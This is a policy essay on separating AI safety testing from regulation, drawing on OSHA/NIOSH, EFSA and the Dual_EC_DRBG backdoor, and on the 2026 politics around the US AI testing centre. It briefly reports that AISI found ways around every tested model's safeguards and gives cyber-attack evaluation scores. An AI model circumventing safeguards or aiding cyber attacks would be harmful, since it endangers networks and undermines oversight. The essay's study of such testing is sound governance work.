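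For AI, the French merger mainly supports the argument for joining research and regulation because expertise is scarce. Two separate bodies would have to compete for the few people who can test frontier models. But France joined a regulator and an institute that had both worked for decades and had written down how they dealt with each other. Turning AISI into a regulator would mean creating an enforcement arm from nothing, and its scientists would have to help build it while keeping up with new models.

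### Forty-two years to adopt a limit on silica dust

The US Congress separated research from enforcement when it passed its workplace safety law in 1970. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), part of the health department, studies hazards and recommends exposure limits. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, sets the limits and inspects workplaces.

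NIOSH sent its recommendations to OSHA in "criteria documents". NIOSH staff, or more often a contractor, reviewed the research on a hazard and drafted the document. Experts from industry, unions and universities commented on the draft, and NIOSH then proposed an exposure limit and measures such as ventilation and medical checks. OSHA could adopt the limit, change it or do nothing.

The case of crystalline silica shows how bad the results of this could be. Workers breathe in the mineral as fine dust when they cut stone or concrete, and it can cause lung cancer and silicosis, an incurable lung disease.

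| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1971 | OSHA adopts its first silica limits |
| 1974 | NIOSH recommends a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air; OSHA announces that it may write a new rule |
| 2003 | OSHA consults small businesses on a draft |
| 2011 | OSHA sends a proposal to the White House, which takes two and a half years to review it |
| 2013 | OSHA publishes the proposal |
| 2016 | OSHA issues the final rule |
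| 2017 | A federal appeals court upholds it |

Beveridge & Diamond's *OSHA Amends Existing Standards for Occupational Exposure to Respirable Crystalline Silica* reports that the 1974 announcement never led to a proposed rule. OSHA's *US Labor Department announces final rule to improve U.S. workers' protection* (2016) describes the eventual rule as the first change to its silica regulations since 1971. Safety+Health's *OSHA releases long-awaited final rule on silica* notes that NIOSH had recommended the new limit of 50 micrograms 42 years earlier.

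The delay probably caused many deaths. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Respirable Crystalline Silica in the Workplace*, OSHA expected the rule to prevent 642 deaths and cost employers just over $1 billion each year. The estimate of deaths describes the modern workforce after the rule has had its full effect, so it can't simply be multiplied by the 42 years of delay.

The separation of NIOSH from OSHA explains part of the general problem. The National Academies' *Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment*, from a 1983 review of how American agencies judged chemical risks, found that few NIOSH criteria documents had led to OSHA standards. It attributed this to the difficulty of coordinating two organisations in different places that answered to different departments. Before 1976 NIOSH chose its own subjects with little or no input from OSHA, and might spend two years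 on a chemical that OSHA had no plans to regulate.

The figures in the same review show that OSHA's rulemaking fell far behind NIOSH's research. By May 1982 NIOSH had sent OSHA documents on nearly 100 substances and other hazards. In its first ten years OSHA set permanent standards for 23 substances or processes, 14 of them in a single rule. At about one rule a year, OSHA would have needed most of a century to work through NIOSH's list one hazard at a time.

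But separation explains little of the delay over silica. OSHA responded to NIOSH within the year, so the finding did reach the regulator. The two agencies were just as separate when they dealt with vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, in that same year, 1974. In January a manufacturer reported that workers had died of a rare liver cancer, and OSHA had an emergency limit in force by April and a permanent one by October. The vinyl chloride limits followed a sudden cluster of deaths and affected a fairly small industry, while a stricter silica limit would affect construction sites and foundries all over the country.

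OSHA also stopped depending on NIOSH. A court had told it to review for itself all the studies behind a proposed standard, and from 1976 it built up its own health staff. So for most of the 42 years, OSHA had both NIOSH's recommendations and its own scientists to judge them. The National Academies' review called this duplication rather than true separation.

After that, OSHA's main obstacle was turning findings into rules. In 1980 the Supreme Court threw out its benzene limit because the agency had not shown that existing exposure posed a significant risk. Employers disputed the cost of controls and whether they were technically possible, and Congress and the White House added more stages of review. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that OSHA standards issued since 1981 had taken more than seven years on average. It blamed added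 procedures, changing priorities and the high standard of proof in court, although it also told OSHA and NIOSH to work together more consistently.

One benefit of separation was that NIOSH's figure stayed on the public record through eight presidencies, and campaigners could cite it against OSHA's weaker limits throughout. If the scientists had worked for OSHA, their managers might have discouraged them from publishing a number the agency did not intend to enforce.

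Congress tried to strengthen the link between research and rules for miners, who have a separate regulator. Under a 1977 law, when NIOSH recommends a mining standard, the regulator has 60 days to propose a rule, refer the matter to a committee, or publish its reasons for refusing. An AI law could sensibly copy this duty by making the regulator respond publicly to AISI's findings by a fixed date. But the duty doesn't require the regulator to adopt a rule, and mines did not get a 50-microgram silica limit until 2024.

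A frontier AI regulator could avoid OSHA's slow rulemaking because it could make decisions about one model from one company, whereas OSHA has to write one rule for a vast number of employers. But it would also have much less time, because open models catch up with closed ones in cyber tasks within about half a year. Even a regulator ten times faster than OSHA's average would often act too late.

### Assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it

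The review of NIOSH and OSHA was part of the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), often called the Red Book. Congress had asked for the report after disputes over saccharin, nitrites in food and formaldehyde in home insulation. Critics accused regulators of distorting the science to support decisions they had already made. A trade group, the American Industrial Health Council, proposed moving the science from the agencies to a central panel of 15 scientists. A bill in Congress proposed the same and would have made the panel's conclusions binding on the agencies.

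The National Academies' Red Book distinguishes risk assessment from risk management. Its opening chapter, *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, defines risk assessment as the "characterization of the potential adverse health effects" of exposure to a hazard. Risk management means comparing the possible responses and choosing one. The choice depends on costs, engineering, politics and what people find acceptable, as well as on the size of the risk.

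Risk assessment has four steps, which the table applies to a chemical and, by analogy, to an AI model.

| Step | For a chemical | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Can it cause cancer? | Can it give usable help with a cyber attack? |
| Dose-response assessment | How does the cancer rate change with the dose? | How does its success change with a larger computing budget or a more skilled user? |
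| Exposure assessment | How many people breathe it in, and how much? | How many people can use it, and how many can get past its safeguards? |
| Risk characterisation | How many extra cancers should we expect, and how sure are we? | How much extra harm should we expect, and how sure are we? |

AISI's published tests mostly cover the first two steps. A regulator would also need the other steps to estimate how much harm a model was likely to do. Those steps depend on facts about users that the developer holds, such as how many accounts it has closed for misuse.

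Risk assessment is clearly distinct from risk management, but the Red Book committee thought it could not be made purely scientific. Toxicologists usually give animals large doses, because small doses produce too few tumours to count. The largest study the committee knew of used 24,000 animals and aimed only to find the dose that raised the tumour rate by 1%. Regulators often worry about risks as small as 1 in 100,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case at that risk, an experimenter would need to expose about 300,000 animals, even if nothing else caused the tumour.

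Scientists therefore draw a curve through the results at high doses and extend it down to low ones. Several curves can fit the same data about equally well but give very different risk estimates at the doses people encounter. One may imply a small risk at any dose, and another no risk below a threshold. Scientists can rule out some curves as biologically implausible, but choosing the more cautious of two plausible ones is partly a policy decision, whoever makes it.

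AI testers make similar choices when they decide how well success on a simulated network predicts success on a real one, or how large a computing budget to assume an attacker has.

### Why the Red Book opposed a separate institution

If assessment always involves some policy judgments, assessors in a separate science body would still make them. The committee warned that the body would then have to become politically accountable itself, which would defeat much of its purpose.

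The National Academies' report also raised practical objections to moving assessment to an outside body. Assessors need to know which options the regulator is considering so they can estimate how much each would reduce exposure. Officials need to hear from the assessors how weak the evidence is and which assumptions the answer depends on. A regulator would also need its own scientists to understand the outside body's work, and waiting for that work would slow decisions. *Recommendations*, the report's closing chapter, attributed the basic problem to sparse and uncertain knowledge, which no reorganisation would fix.

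The committee did not say that every agency should combine the two jobs in one office. It concluded that it could not tell how much separation was best for a particular agency, and it objected specifically to moving assessment out of the agencies altogether. It wanted them to keep the distinction clear in other ways:

- by writing down the risk assessment, with its assumptions and gaps, before deciding whether to regulate
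- by agreeing guidelines in advance for choices such as which curve to use
- by having a standing panel of independent scientists review the assessment before the agency announced what it planned to do

The review panel's advice would not bind the agency, and its comments would be public. The committee had seen a regulator proceed without such a review. In 1979 the Food and Drug Administration announced that it would act against nitrite, a meat preservative, before its own scientists had a chance to evaluate the critical data.

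The panel would also review decisions not to regulate. This is the most useful part of the plan for AI, because no developer will appeal when a regulator wrongly clears its model. A standing panel that could choose to review any assessment, including a favourable one, would partly make up for the lack of appeals.

The Red Book's advice is sensible, but its evidence was thin, as the committee admitted. The committee had no agreed way to measure the quality of an assessment and relied heavily on its members' experience. It studied four agencies, mostly in the 1970s, and chose not to look at other countries. It found that no structure had clearly produced better assessments, which may mean that structure matters little, or that nobody had collected the data to show that it matters.

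### The European Food Safety Authority

Two decades later the European Union did much of what the Red Book had advised against. In 1996 the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. A European Parliament inquiry then criticised the Commission for putting the beef market ahead of public health. The Commission's agriculture department, which was responsible for that market, also ran the scientific committee advising on the disease.

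In 2002 the EU created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses risks in food, animal feed and pesticides. It cannot ban anything. The Commission and the member states decide what to do, and the Commission must take EFSA's opinion into account.

After the same crisis, Britain's Parliament gave food safety to a new Food Standards Agency, which opened in 2000, because the agriculture ministry had been responsible for both helping farmers and protecting consumers. The new agency both assesses risks and regulates, whereas the EU separated assessment from decisions. But Britain and the EU both took food safety away from the people who promoted farming, as Congress had taken nuclear safety away from those who promoted nuclear power.

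EFSA has avoided some of the trouble between NIOSH and OSHA because the law ties its work to decisions. The Commission sends it formal questions, usually with deadlines, so its assessors mostly study matters that need a decision. Commission officials may attend meetings of its scientific panels and explain what they need, but may not try to influence the discussion. This partly addresses the concern in the Red Book that assessors and officials would stop talking to each other.

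A regulator can act quickly on research done by a separate body. In 2012 the European Commission asked EFSA how three neonicotinoid insecticides affected bees. EFSA reported in January 2013 that some uses posed a high risk. The member states could not agree on a response, and the Commission restricted the chemicals itself in May. The rule came about four months after the finding, compared with 42 years for silica, where one body also did the science and another decided. The Commission had asked EFSA because it was already considering action. It could also restrict the insecticides because they needed its approval to stay on the market, whereas OSHA had no such approval to withdraw from silica dust.

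EFSA's conclusions have been disputed despite the separation. In 2015 it found that the weedkiller glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people, a few months after the World Health Organization's cancer agency had called it a probable cause. The two had looked at somewhat different evidence, and the cancer agency asked whether glyphosate could cause cancer at all, while EFSA was preparing advice on whether it was safe as people used it. Critics also objected that EFSA relied on unpublished studies that the manufacturers had paid for.

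As that objection suggests, the comparison with AI is limited mainly because AISI has less power than EFSA to obtain evidence. EFSA has no large laboratory for repeating companies' experiments. It reads studies that applicants must submit, and a company that submits too little may not get its product approved. AISI runs its own tests but cannot require developers to give it access to their models. A British regulator that could refuse or delay a release would bring AISI closer to EFSA's position, because developers would need a favourable decision and so have a reason to supply the evidence.

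Since 2021, the EU has required companies planning to apply for approval to notify EFSA of each study they commission before it begins, which makes it harder to hide unfavourable results. EFSA also publishes the studies, apart from confidential details. An AI regulator could similarly ask developers to register their main safety tests before running them, so that a developer whose safeguards failed four out of five tests could not submit only the one they passed.

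## Whether a state laboratory can stay independent of ministers and companies

A law can separate scientists from the officials who act on their findings, as EU law does for food. But ministers still choose who runs the laboratory and set its budget, and an AI laboratory hires many of its staff from the companies whose models it tests. The laboratory's independence depends on whether it can report a finding that a minister or a developer would rather suppress.

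### The American centre in 2026

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, as the American centre was then called. The White House removed him four days into the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's dispute with Anthropic at the time, according to a Wall Street Journal story that also ran in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) instead reports that the department picked somebody else while Burns was still being onboarded.

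Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over. On 5 May the centre announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki's *News-CAISI-Google-Microsoft-xAI-May-2026* (2026). White House officials then told the centre to take down the announcement while they finished an executive order on AI security.

Trump signed the order on 2 June. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out the order. CAISI continued testing models internally. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

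The halt was partial. On 17 July NIST (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Six days later it released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of AISI's 32-step simulated attack on average, while the best American models, which the text does not name, reached step 28.5.

Even the reports on Chinese models covered less than before. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, complained in August that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in those models. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told the centre to study this and publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna also claimed that the White House had forced out Fall, who resigned on 20 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the department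 called it a resignation. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reports that an official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been the centre's acting head since then.

In October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

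On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, relies on two anonymous former officials, but it fits the October report. Its claim that the centre has stopped publishing its research is a little too broad, because in October the centre and two security agencies issued voluntary guidance on AI incidents, NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). But a mid-November copy of the NIST news list shows no model assessment after Kimi K3.

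Later that month Trump replaced Cairncross with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton is acting national cyber director while the Senate considers a permanent one, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. If CAISSI's officials were reporting to Cairncross, they had a new supervisor within weeks, and he also runs the country's intelligence agencies.

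### More influence or altered findings

Some supporters of the move towards the White House told the Associated Press that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI.

The events of June support this. Transformer reports that Fall was briefed on the technical abilities of one of Anthropic's new models, and that his office seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline. The tests apparently had little effect on the government's decision. CAISI was a unit of a standards agency inside a large department, and nobody in government had to listen to it.

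AISI has been closer to its government than CAISI, its American counterpart. AISI's chief technology officer also advised the prime minister until September, and Transformer thinks the lab has more influence in government than CAISI does. AISI has almost six times as much money, even counting a loan that raises CAISI's funds this year from $10 million to about $15 million. OpenAI's published notes on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list weaknesses that AISI found but none that CAISI found.

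Critics fear that officials close to the president could change or tone down the centre's findings to please technology companies. There is no public evidence that this has happened. The documented problem is that findings are not made public, so outsiders cannot compare what the scientists wrote with what the White House says, which makes any changes harder to detect.

British ministers have also kept findings private, but Andy Burnham published AISI's warning of 29 November on the day he received it. The warning supported his call for an international agreement, so publishing it did him little political harm. His response to a finding that embarrassed him would be a better test of AISI's independence.

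Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needs "executive discretion and secrecy". He thought this overshadowed consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. If the government decides which dangers a laboratory looks for, the laboratory may mislead the public even when it reports accurately on everything it tests.

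### Executive Order 14409

The June order gave three parts of the government 60 days to set up tests of AI models' cyber abilities. They were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process with five steps:

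1. The agencies write classified tests and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer that chooses to take part asks the government whether a model it is working on reaches the threshold.
3. The NSA's director decides, after consulting CISA and the White House's cyber and science advisers.
4. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
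5. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can start strengthening their defences.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

The NSA has sound reasons to keep the tests secret. Publishing them would make the scores unreliable and might reveal software flaws that the agency knows about. But secrecy prevents outside scientists from checking whether the threshold makes sense, which is why the Federation of American Scientists wants independent assessors with security clearance.

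The order does not mention CAISI and only requires the agencies to consult the director of its parent, NIST. Some officials complained to The Wall Street Journal's sources that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* limits the centre to leading "unclassified evaluations", so it cannot lead the classified ones, though CNA reports that it has some role in the new framework. CAISI still tests whether AI models can help with biological and chemical weapons, because the order covers only cyber abilities.

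In August officials told a few companies that they would not publish the framework. The same officials planned a public event that month to promote it, according to Semafor.

### How testing became control over releases

In June, before the framework existed, the government intervened twice in the release of American models. It had a legal power in one case and only made a request in the other.

The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both off the market. Export controls are law, but they exist to keep technology from foreigners, and the department can use them without showing that a model failed a published safety test. Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle among people with access to the president, including the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and several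 business leaders. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic's safety to Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. Amazon has invested in Anthropic but also sells its own models. Its concerns may have been justified, but a company with commercial interests in the outcome was able to raise them privately with a cabinet member.

Later that month two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. An unnamed source said the offices made the request because GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Mythos. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved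 the model. OpenAI complied, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company did not want this to become the norm. The government later approved a wider release.

OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose two products to export controls, so it had good reason to treat the request as an order. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, similarly describes the June framework as voluntary in form but with mandatory implications.

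The government may have been right to delay both companies' models, since AISI's results show that models of this kind can attack weakly defended networks. But no minister or agency had to publish a reason, and the companies had no set procedure for contesting the request to OpenAI. The public cannot tell whether test results supported the decisions or had nothing to do with them.

### A NIST standard with a suspected back door

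NIST has had trouble with the NSA before. In 2006 NIST published a standard for generating random numbers, which computers use to make encryption keys. Anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys and read the messages. The standard offered four methods, and one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

This method uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points mathematicians can add together. The generator keeps a secret number *s*. Adding *P* to itself *s* times gives *sP*, and nobody can feasibly recover *s* from *sP*. The generator publishes most of the digits of the horizontal coordinate of *sQ* as its random output, and takes the horizontal coordinate of *sP* as its next secret number.

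The weakness appears if somebody knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person can recover the point *sQ* from the output and multiply it by *d*:

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

The result contains the generator's next secret number, which determines everything the generator produces afterwards. The generator leaves out 16 binary digits of each output, so an attacker would have to try about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly. Whoever chose the two points could have chosen them so as to know *d*.

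Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, explained this publicly in August 2007, but NIST kept the method in its standard. In September 2013, newspapers citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using the method, and formally removed it in 2015. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA knew *d*.

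NIST's cryptographers had wondered about the points before publishing the standard. One of them, John Kelsey, asked in 2004 where *Q* came from. A colleague on the project replied that the NSA had rejected a more open way of choosing it, and that he was not free to discuss it publicly. In 2014 a panel of outside experts told NIST to build up its own expertise so that it could reject the NSA's advice when necessary.

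NIST's formal independence from the NSA did not protect it, because it relied on the NSA's expertise and accepted its secrecy. Publication helped, since two outsiders found the weakness just by reading the standard, but NIST acted only six years later, after a leak. The NSA's current tests of AI models are classified, so outsiders are even less likely to find mistakes in them. The October guidance that CAISI wrote with the NSA and CISA is less worrying because anyone can read and criticise all ten of its recommended practices.

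### Staff who come from developers and return to them

AISI's technical staff come from universities, AI safety groups, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many took a pay cut to join, according to a September column in Mint. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety at the American centre, used to lead research at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. An institute that refused to hire such people would have trouble testing frontier models.

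The larger risk comes from the jobs testers may take later. A tester who earns £145,000 at most, and could earn far more at a developer, has a reason not to annoy a future employer. The effect may be small, because developers also want to hire people who are good at finding weaknesses, and testers can show that skill in their work. People who accept a pay cut to test models for the state probably care about the work. But the public has to rely on their character, because it cannot see most of what they find.

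Senior people have also gone to work for AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, left in February 2025 and soon joined Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025 and said he would give the money to charity. These moves show how few people work in this field and how easily the same people can end up on both sides of an access agreement, though neither shows that a company influenced a test.

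AISI's staff also sign strict non-disclosure agreements. Such an agreement can protect a company's legitimate secrets without letting the company decide whether the public learns that its safeguards failed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that safeguards differ greatly but does not identify whose were weak.

Developers also publish some of AISI's findings in the documents that accompany a new model, where they can choose which weaknesses to mention and how serious to make them sound. AISI could correct a misleading account, but it needs the same company's consent to test the next model.

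The companies do not seem to regard the testers as a threat. OpenAI asked the administration to preserve CAISI's power and proposed giving it more resources and responsibilities. This may mean that CAISI is competent. Companies may also prefer it to the security agencies, which might slow their releases, analysts told The Wall Street Journal.

The American centre's mission contains a further conflict. According to its page, the centre is the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government and is meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. If it found a serious danger in an American model, the finding would give foreign regulators a reason to restrict that model. Oduro (2025) argues in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* that the 2025 change of name and mission moved the centre towards industry and away from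 academics and civil society groups. She adds that the tension had existed from the start, because NIST belongs to a department that serves business.

### The dispute over AISI's new name

Ministers changed AISI's name and remit in February 2025 with a press release, without needing a vote in Parliament. The same release announced an agreement between the government and Anthropic on using AI in public services. The technology department was therefore in charge of testing Anthropic's models while it looked for ways to use them.

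Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, responded to the change on the group's behalf. She saw AISI's plan to work with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as part of a shift towards using frontier AI for defence. She welcomed signs that AISI might study the risks, such as adversaries extracting sensitive data from a model. But she warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could clear systems before they were ready, and said that evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships".

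AISI's later work counters part of this criticism. The institute has found ways around the safeguards of every system it examined, which suggests that it does not approve models uncritically. But most of those results concern misuse by the public. They provide little evidence about whether a model is reliable enough for a military system, which was Khlaaf's main concern.

The loss of work on bias is a clearer case of political control. Ministers removed the subject without having to show that anyone else would take it on, and they could remove another subject the same way. A small institute cannot study everything, and ministers may reasonably decide that another body should study bias. But if AISI's remit had been in an act of Parliament, they would have needed Parliament's consent to narrow it.

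### What five remedies would have prevented

People who want to protect a public laboratory can choose from several familiar safeguards. The table tests five of them against the cases above.

| Remedy | What it could have prevented | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed term for the director | Burns's removal after four days, if the law also limited dismissal | The halt in published assessments |
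| A statutory duty to publish | The halt, at least for CAISI's own tests | The NSA's classified tests |
| Multi-year funding | None of the events of 2026, though it makes threats to the budget less effective | Political instructions of every kind |
| An outside scientific board | Much of NIST's delay over the random-number generator | The decisions on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 |
| Limits on later employment | A director's quick move to a developer | Control by the White House |

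A fixed term protects a director only if the president cannot easily end it. The head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term, but Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer from the post in August 2025, hours after the bureau published weak employment figures. She had served less than two years. The bureau kept publishing its monthly figures because it follows a calendar of release dates that it sets in advance.

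A similar calendar would help an AI laboratory more than a fixed term would. The law could require the laboratory to publish a short report on every frontier model it tests, naming the model and giving the main results, within perhaps 60 days of the model's release. A developer could check the draft for trade secrets and dangerous details but could not veto the conclusions. A minister who wanted to withhold a report on security grounds would have to tell the legislature that it existed, so a halt like the one in June could not happen quietly. The AI Action Plan's instruction to publish "as appropriate" was too vague to have this effect.

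The duty has two weaknesses. Ministers could move sensitive tests to an agency the law did not cover, as the June order did with cyber tests, so the duty should apply to the test and not only to the laboratory. A company could also refuse a voluntary test if it knew the result would become public, so the duty would work best alongside a legal power to demand access.

Congress is considering the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the American centre's current functions into statute and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House spending rules allow, according to Transformer. The bill would also order a study of moving the centre out of NIST. Some members of Congress have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or Defense department, since the main purpose of the Commerce Department, which contains NIST, is economic growth. The Energy Department would give the centre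 access to supercomputers, while the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA, would bring more secrecy.

AISI has a funding plan that runs to 2030, but a later government could change it. Long budgets are useful mainly because they let a laboratory offer secure jobs and buy computing power without worrying each year about pleasing a minister.

An outside board would need the power to start its own inquiries. In 2007 such a board could have asked NIST to explain where *P* and *Q* came from, and published the answer or reported that NIST gave none. For AI, a few members with security clearance could examine the NSA's threshold and say publicly whether they thought it reasonable, without revealing the tests. Scientific academies could nominate the members, because a board that a minister picks and can dismiss would add little independence.

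Limits on later employment hurt hiring the most, since a tester who has accepted lower pay may not also accept a ban on returning to industry. The state could pay people during the ban. If ten senior AISI testers left each year, paying each a full year's salary at the top rate would cost £1.45 million, or about 2.4% of the £60 million a year planned for the institute. Under a cheaper rule, new recruits could not work on their former employer's models for a year and would have to sell any shares in AI companies. With such a rule, the White House could have kept Burns as director and had somebody else oversee the tests of Anthropic's models.
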